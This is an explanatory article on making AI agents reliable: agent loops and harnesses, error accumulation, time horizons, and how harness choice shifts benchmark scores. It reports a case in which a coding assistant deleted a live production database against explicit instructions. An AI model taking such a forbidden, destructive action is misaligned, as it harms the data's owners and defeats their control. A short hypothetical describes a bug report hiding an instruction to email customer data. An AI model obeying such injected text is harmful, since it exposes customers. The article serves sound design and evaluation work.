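# System design for reliable AI agents: tests, checkpoints, external memory, limited actions and human review

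## What an AI agent is and how a model error becomes damage

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, that acts through other software over many steps. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as text, and the model chooses again until the task is done or something stops the run. Companies use agents to write and repair programs, answer customers, search the web and move data between systems. The agents' actions can change files, send emails and make card payments. No model gets every step right, so the amount of harm depends heavily on whether the software and procedures around the model catch a mistake, undo it, limit its effects or let it through.

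### The agent loop

Suppose a company sells a service by subscription, and customers who switch plans mid-month pay too much. A programmer writes a test, a small program that runs the billing code on a made-up customer and compares the result with the right amount. The test fails, and the programmer asks a coding agent to fix the code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, lists the steps an agent might take on such a request: run the tests to see what fails, read the error message, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

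*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message for the user.

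An agent's *tools* are the operations open to the model, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. The *harness* is everything around the model that runs it as an agent, including the loop, the tools, the handling of text, the checks and the stopping rules. A *step* is one decision by the model and the action it triggers, so the bug fix above takes about six steps. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps in one run. The *context window* is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Bolin notes that a model may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, and because the history goes back into the prompt each time, a long run can fill the window.

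*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reduces the harness to three procedures. The first builds the context *c* from the current state of the run, and the model then samples an action *a* from a probability distribution that depends on *c*. The second executes *a*, collects the result and updates the state. The third decides whether to stop. Under this definition, an agent is a pair of a model and a harness, so changing either one makes a different agent. Because actions are sampled, the same model can produce different actions from the same context.

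Some harness code always runs between the model's choice and its effect. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, that the harness can validate, reject or repair a proposed action before executing it. Most of what system design can do for reliability relies on this chance to intervene.

In the basic agent loop, a run ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message. Nothing checks whether that message is true. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says a flight is booked, but the actual outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

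### From a wrong step to damage

Long before anyone built AI agents, engineers of fault-tolerant computers needed terms for how a small defect grows into a breakdown. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and errors can go undetected for a long time.

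In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes how faults, errors and failures are linked. Activating a fault produces an error, the error propagates until it becomes a failure, and the failure of one system causes a fault in the next. The chain therefore starts again at every boundary between components. This description fits agents because a model sits inside a harness, and the harness sits inside a company's other systems.

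The agent finds the function in the billing code that calculates the amount due and rewrites it. The new version handles plan changes correctly. But the same function also calculates bills for yearly subscribers, who have already paid, and the new version bills them again every month. The agent never opened the file that would have shown this. The company's tests cover only monthly plans, so they all pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.

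The bad edit is a failure of one component, the model. In the billing program it is a dormant fault, because it has no effect until the billing run on the first of the month reaches a yearly subscriber. The program then writes a wrong amount into its list of charges, which is an error. The program fails when it sends the list to the card company. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, and a written specification can itself contain faults, so this counts as a failure even though the tests passed.

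*Damage* is the harm that a failure does outside the system. In this case, it is the money missing from four hundred accounts, the overdraft fees and the cancelled subscriptions. The 2004 paper covers damage under the severity of failures, but it should be a separate link in the chain because the same failure can do a great deal of harm or none, depending on what lies downstream. If the card company rejects the charges as duplicates, for example, the customers lose no money.

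Many errors never cause damage. According to Avižienis and colleagues, deliberate or accidental redundancy in the system may absorb the error, or the system may overwrite the wrong part of its state before using it, or never use it at all. For example, if an agent writes a faulty function but rewrites it three steps later, before anything has used it, the error has no consequences. The number of mistakes a model makes is therefore a poor guide to damage. A better guide is the number of *uncaught errors*, which are wrong steps that no part of the system detects and repairs before they matter.

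The billing mistake could have ended at several points. A note in the project's files that yearly plans share the function might have *prevented* it. A test with a yearly subscriber would have *detected* it seconds after the edit, and the harness could then have *undone* it by restoring the old file, with only a few minutes' work lost. Restoring the file is not enough once the new code runs on the company's servers, but limits can *contain* the damage. Without permission to release code, the agent could not have put the mistake there on its own, and a payment system that refuses a second charge within a paid year would have blocked the wrong charges and logged the attempts. A *person* could have stopped the mistake by reading the edit before release or by checking the month's total before the charges went out. After that, the company can only send refunds, which offset the charges without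 erasing them, and any reversal of the overdraft fees is up to the customers' banks.

An action is reversible if the people or software in charge can restore the earlier state, and irreversible if they can only compensate for the damage. The same action can be either, depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and an edit to billing code is reversible until the first charge goes out. The harness for Anthropic's coding agent saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so the user can restore the earlier version. It cannot undo actions on remote databases, deployments or calls to other companies' services, so those have to be controlled beforehand through permissions.

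Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and through its public programming interface. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as a message to an outside recipient. This is much weaker evidence about damage than about the typical action, because a tiny fraction of a very large number of actions may still account for most of the harm. Software engineering also dominated the sample, and programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, so an agent that handles payments or correspondence would probably take a larger share of risky or irreversible actions.

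### Capability, reliability, safety and security

People often say that an agent "works" or "is safe" when they mean one of four different things.

*Capability* is whether the agent can do the task at all. If it repairs the billing code correctly in one attempt out of ten, it has shown the capability. *Reliability* is whether it does so every time; Avižienis and colleagues define it as continuity of correct service. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a set of metrics for reliability and argue that a very capable system can be erratic, while a less capable one can be dependable within the range of tasks it handles.

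How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reads everything before accepting it, but unacceptable where its output is the final action.

Dependability engineers use *safety* in a narrow sense, to describe how severe a system's failures are. The term doesn't cover whether a model has good values or refuses harmful requests. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, and they call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. An agent that fails half the time by stopping with an error message is unreliable but quite safe. An agent that does nothing is even safer, which is one reason not to optimise for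 safety alone. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues cite a severe failure in which the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a live production database despite instructions that forbade it.

*Security* is whether the system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. If a customer's bug report contains a hidden instruction to email the subscriber list to a stranger, a secure system does not send the list. Reliability figures are almost no guide to security, because they measure how often failures happen when nobody is choosing inputs to cause them. An attacker who finds a weakness that ordinary use would hit once in a million runs can exploit it on every run. Rabanser and colleagues measure behaviour under natural variation and incidental faults and leave attacks out, so a good score on their metrics is not evidence of security.

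### Expected loss

To compare agents that fail in different ways, one needs a quantity that combines how often with how badly. The usual choice is *expected loss*. List the kinds of failure, give each a probability per task *p* and a severity *s* in money or some other unit, and add up the products:

L = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Rabanser and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which risk is the probability that something goes wrong times the average severity when it does. They take it from Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper on the definition of risk.

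Suppose two hypothetical agents do the same maintenance work. Agent A runs on the better model and fails in 20 tasks out of 1,000. Nineteen of these failures break something visibly and each cost $50 of a programmer's time. In the twentieth, the agent deletes customer records, which costs $200,000. Agent B runs on a weaker model and fails in 100 tasks out of 1,000, but its harness gives it no access to customer records, and each failure costs $50.

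| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 100 |
| Minor failures, $50 each | 19 | 100 |
| Deleted records, $200,000 each | 1 | 0 |
| Expected loss per task | $200.95 | $5.00 |

Agent B fails five times as often as agent A, but its average loss per task is about a fortieth as large. Agent A still does worse when the value of successful work is counted. If each success is worth $100, agent A earns $98 per task on average and loses about $201, while agent B earns $90 and loses $5. To match agent B's average loss, agent A would have to delete the records no more than about once in 49,000 tasks.

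A buyer who tested both agents would quite likely pick the wrong one. Agent A has a 0.999 chance of deleting nothing on each task, so its chance of deleting nothing in a 200-task trial is 0.999^200, or about 82%. In that case, the buyer would see agent A fail a fifth as often as the other agent, and no more seriously.

Expected loss is only as accurate as its inputs, which for rare failures are mostly guesses. The choice of severity scale can also change which agent looks safer. Rabanser and colleagues grade violations of an agent's constraints at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst kind counts four times as much as the mildest, and agent A would come out as the safer of the two. Avižienis and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for failures whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or cannot be compared with it at all. An average also treats one loss of $200,000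 like 4,000 losses of $50, though a small firm may survive only the small losses. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide such rare disasters, and they treat it as a hard constraint that must not worsen. When an agent can reach something irreplaceable, it seems right to compare agents by expected loss only after ruling out failures that would be unacceptable even once.

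Agent B has the worse model, so its advantage comes from its harness. A designer who cannot improve the model can still make a wrong step less likely to become a failure, or make the failure less severe, mainly by using five kinds of safeguard. Tests and other automatic checks accept or reject the agent's work before anything depends on it. Checkpoints save states that a run can return to after a wrong step. External memory keeps instructions, facts and progress outside the context window, where the agent or its harness can read them later. Limits on action restrict what the agent can reach or change, regardless of the model's output. Human review holds selected actions until a person approves them.

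## How errors accumulate over long sequences of actions

The billing repair took the coding agent about six steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the repair needs all six to be right, it succeeds about 94% of the time. Coding agents make hundreds of tool calls for some requests. At the same accuracy, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time and a 300-step job about 5% of the time.

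### The simplest model

Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of them must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, however the others went. The chance that two independent steps both go right is p × p, so the chance for the whole task is

P(success) = pⁿ

The same equation gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen probability *s*. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, and therefore

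n = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *horizon length* for the number of steps an agent can take before its probability of having made no errors falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 steps at p = 0.999.

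When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69/e, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy reduces errors by this much, but the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can appear to slow on short benchmarks while the length of tasks agents can complete keeps growing exponentially.

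Under the formula, an agent that needs better than even odds of success must take on shorter tasks or make fewer errors per step. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step has at least a 99% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 10 steps. To succeed 99% of the time on 100-step tasks, an agent can make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

### Catching and repairing errors

So far the model has no harness in it. Let *c* be the share of errors that some part of the system catches and repairs before they matter. Only the uncaught errors then count, so the effective error rate is e(1 − c), and the chance of success becomes

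P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

For an agent with a 1% error rate:

| Errors caught and repaired | Effective error rate | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Catching and fixing 90% of an agent's errors helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many. Most system design for agents relies on this arithmetic, which assumes that the system's checks accurately identify the wrong steps and that each repair is complete and introduces no new mistake.

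The value of *c* depends on how quickly the system notices an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In a simple version, a contaminated run has a fixed chance *r* of recovering at each step and a fixed chance *f* of failing for good. The share of errors that end in recovery is then

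c = r / (r + f)

With a 20% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of final failure per step, the system repairs 80% of its errors. If the errors are harder to spot and the chance of recovery drops to 5%, it repairs only half. For the agent in the table, this drop lowers the success rate over 100 steps from about 82% to about 61%. According to the paper, long-run survival in its model depends mainly on the recovery rate, and early, hidden errors are associated with a low rate. The faulty billing function was such an error, since nothing in the run gave the agent a reason to look at it again.

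### Unequal steps and survivable errors

Real tasks mix trivial steps with hard ones. An agent that averages 99% accuracy per step on a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time if the risk of error is the same at every step. If the agent is certain to get 98 of the steps right but has a 50% chance at each of the other two, its average is still 99%, but it succeeds only 25% of the time. The second task is much easier to protect, though, because only the two hard steps need checking. A check that catches and corrects 90% of the errors at those steps raises the success rate to 90%.

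Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose half of an agent's 100-step tasks are easy, with 99.9% accuracy per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is again 99%, but the agent completes about 53% of the tasks, because most of the errors occur in the hard half. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on how coding agents have changed the company's research, gives an example of such differences. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

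Agents can recover from some errors, so assuming that every error is fatal is usually too pessimistic. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within agents' runs and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors by themselves. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors that were the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% of those that were a different type. An agent with a 1% error rate that repaired 56.8% of its errors would complete 65% of 100-step tasks, up from 37% if every error were fatal. This estimate is rough, because the study also found that an agent can recover from one error and still fail the task because of another.

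*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 trajectories in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Recovery probably varies widely with the task and with how visible its errors are, so a designer would do better to measure it than to rely on a published figure.

### Self-conditioning

The simplest model also treats steps as independent, so a mistake at step 20 does not affect step 21. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a tedious but easy task, in which they gave a language model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. Because the researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, any wrong total was a mistake in carrying out the plan.

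The experiment tested two families of openly available models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have dropped well below its starting level.

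To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with invented ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was below its initial level, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest this happens because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

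Making the models larger solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. The *thinking* versions of Qwen3, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, showed no self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

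Thinking also let models do far more additions in a single turn. The team measured how many additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the pⁿ formula, those figures correspond to about one error in 9,750, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. All three models date from 2025, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most work people give agents.

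Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it reduces the chance of recovery but cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run. It therefore matters most in tasks where an agent can still succeed after an error. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They made these judgements by hand and acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

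Later experiments have mostly confirmed that errors in the context hurt performance, and they cast doubt on whether thinking always prevents this. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the models' new attempts repeated the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check removed the effect. The two results are compatible, since a thinking model can ignore old totals in a sum but has good reason to reread a failed attempt at the problem it is solving.

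*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* objects to most of the studies that only observe agents at work, because a hard problem could by itself produce several errors in a row. This objection does not apply when researchers plant the errors themselves. *Pigeonholing* (2026) inserted wrong answers drawn at random, and accuracy still fell as their number grew. Training models on prompts that contained artificial errors made them considerably more robust, though the paper warns that this does not protect against every kind of bad context.

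The harness can address the problem more directly by controlling what the model sees. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, performance improved significantly. They could drop older turns because a running total depends only on the previous total, but most real tasks need older information. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then filled their context windows sooner, and the thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping the state in writing also seems to help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that an explicit, written counter stayed correct in its tests, while models made errors in a count they kept implicitly in a related study of 196 dependent tool calls. After a failed attempt, a harness should therefore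 probably return to a checkpoint and also remove the attempt from the context, if redoing the work is practical.

### METR's time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may do in three tool calls what another does in thirty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks and runs the agent on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating success to task length, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Neither horizon measures how long the agent itself takes.

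METR originally estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. The agent could therefore do tasks of a little over two hours about half the time, but a user who could tolerate only one failure in five had to keep to tasks less than a fifth as long.

Horizons have since grown a great deal, and METR has found them harder to measure. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to show the limit of its ability.

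In November 2026 METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker where the work required judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week. That figure is third-hand and is for a 50% horizon, so it is little help in judging which week-long tasks anyone could safely leave to an agent.

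The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also lists ways in which its original tasks differ from real ones, including automatic scoring, the absence of other agents and the fact that very few of the tasks are "punishing" (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). An agent that does well on forgiving tasks may do much worse at work where one mistake can cause damage.

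### Constant and declining hazard rates

Buyers of agents often need 99% success or better, and METR does not measure that directly. Estimating it from the 50% horizon requires an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, borrows one from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that failure has not happened yet. If it is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

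P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The formula has the same form as pⁿ, with human minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

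He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a second parameter, *k*:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but nearly the same k as older ones.

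For any required success rate *s*, the formula gives a horizon of T₅₀ × (ln s / ln 0.5)^(1/k). For an agent with a 50% horizon (T₅₀) of 10 hours and a required success rate of 99%, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.0145. At k = 1, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. At k = 0.6, the exponent is 1.67, so the multiplier falls to 0.00086 and the horizon to about 31 seconds.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
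|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard succeeds more often on very long tasks than one with a constant hazard, but less often on short tasks, which is a problem when those tasks have to go right. GPT-5's original figures fit this pattern. Its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes with a constant hazard and 21 minutes with k = 0.6, and METR's estimate is 25 minutes.

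OpenAI's data, which come from actual research work, support the same conclusion. In October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length should have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. The actual rate was 14 points higher, a gap that rounding is unlikely to explain, although the comparison is crude because the longer tasks may have been of a different kind.

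Hamilton's fit compares success on tasks of different lengths and does not track when an agent goes wrong within a run, so it does not show that an agent becomes more dependable the longer it runs. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others are nearly impossible, long tasks will show more success than a constant hazard predicts, even if the risk within each run never changes. Ord suggested in 2025 that mixing people of different ability could explain the human curve in this way. The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The hazard can therefore fall across tasks even if self-conditioning makes errors more likely as a run continues.

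The 31-second estimate is no more reliable than the 9-minute one. Ord warns that the log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which would turn 31 seconds into about 10 minutes. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. With the human value of k, the formula gives a person with a 10-hour horizon a 99% horizon of less than half a second, which is hardly meaningful.

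A company that needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time will have to test it on tasks like the company's own. If the runs are independent, about 300 without a failure would support a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

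## Why a deployed system's reliability differs from its model's benchmark score

Running an agent 300 times on a company's own tasks takes time and money. A benchmark score is free, because someone else has already run the model on a fixed set of tasks and published the share it completed. It would be convenient if that share were also a good estimate of how often the company's own agent will succeed. A short argument suggests that it isn't:

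1. A benchmark scores a model in one particular harness.
2. The score is an average over tasks, and each task usually gets a single run.
3. The score counts failures without weighing them.
4. Deployment changes the harness, the inputs and the cost of failure.

So a model's benchmark score and the reliability of a deployed system that uses it can differ, and neither determines the other. This argument doesn't establish how large the difference is or which is higher. If changing the harness moved scores by only a point, for example, it would hardly matter which harness the benchmark used.

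### One model in different harnesses

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% in a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models, but the higher one is probably more relevant to a customer who plans to use OpenAI's features.

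*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more results in which the model stayed the same and the harness changed. Most come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Change of harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
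| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to xAI's own | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent to HAL Generalist | 68% to 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | SWE-agent to HAL Generalist | 46% to 12% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | Before and after automated tuning | 69.7% to 77.0% |

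These gaps are large by the field's standards. When six leading models ran in the SEAL harness on SWE-bench Pro, their scores differed by only 4.9 points, about half of what Claude Opus 4.5 gained by moving to Claude Code. But several of the figures Zhang and colleagues gathered come from companies' own pages, and nobody keeps a list of harness swaps that made no difference. The table is therefore better evidence that large gaps occur than of their typical size.

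In a controlled experiment, the team also tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries, no compression of long histories and no checks. The improved one compressed the history and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step and could roll back to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
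|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. A different model ranked first in each harness, but Kimi K2.6 led in the improved harness by only one attempt out of 200.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger shift in ranking. They scored 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and one of the benchmarks was a set of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 36 of these tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 31. In PI, which has only four basic tools, Claude completed 19 and GPT completed 38. Claude therefore led by 7.9 percentage points in OpenHands and trailed by 30.2 in PI.

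The logs show some reasons why a harness suits one model better than another. PI lets a command run forever unless the model sets a time limit. GPT-6 Astra set one on more than half of its commands, but 34 PI runs across two benchmarks got stuck in a command that never returned. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats a failing action. This ended 48 runs of Kimi K3, which kept sending edit requests with a required part missing. Kimi K3 avoided that mistake in a harness with separate tools for writing and editing files.

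Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. Its drop from 36 tasks to 19 is much less likely to be luck.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, once each. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the harness OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because it repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the command line instead. Stronger models' average scores generally depended less on the harness.

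### Harness swaps compared with plain reruns

An agent's score can vary between identical runs, so some of these gaps would have appeared even with the same harness. Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, and then repeated runs with nothing changed. For each pair of runs, they counted the tasks that passed in one and failed in the other.

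On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning with the same model and harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best across the seven models. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks. On those, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average.

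One result shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that would have been significant in a standard test on that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

The choice of harness affected cost much more than task success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but Liu and Han detected no gain in completed tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was only 8%.

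Their rerun figures help show how much of the Harness-Bench gaps could be noise. Luck usually widens the gap between the best and worst of seven noisy scores. If 13% of tasks change outcome between runs, seven runs of one unchanged agent on 274 tasks would typically differ by about 4 points from best to worst. A 5-point gap between harnesses could therefore be mostly noise, but a 9.5-point gap probably isn't, and Qwen's 39-point gap certainly isn't.

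Wang and colleagues tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times, and divided the variation in scores by its source. The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the fit between a particular model and harness for another 12%, and differences between reruns for 18%.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, so changing the model could not have moved the scores much. In the medical study, whether the harness mattered more than the model depended on which models Wang and colleagues included. For questions about long patient histories, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models when they included all five models, but 1.45 times when they included only the three in their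 main comparison.

The range of harnesses matters in the same way. Liu and Han compared three programming harnesses already in use, whose developers have presumably fixed the worst faults. Zhang and colleagues included one without retries or any way to shorten a long history. Some published gaps also reflect how well a harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

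Averaging results over models partly cancels some real effects of the harness. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set. A plausible cause of the loss with Qwen is that OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed.

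Many of the large effects, like this one, seem to come from failures between the model and its tools. Wang and colleagues found that harnesses often differed more in whether a run produced an answer than in how good the answers were. On clinical calculations and patient histories, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

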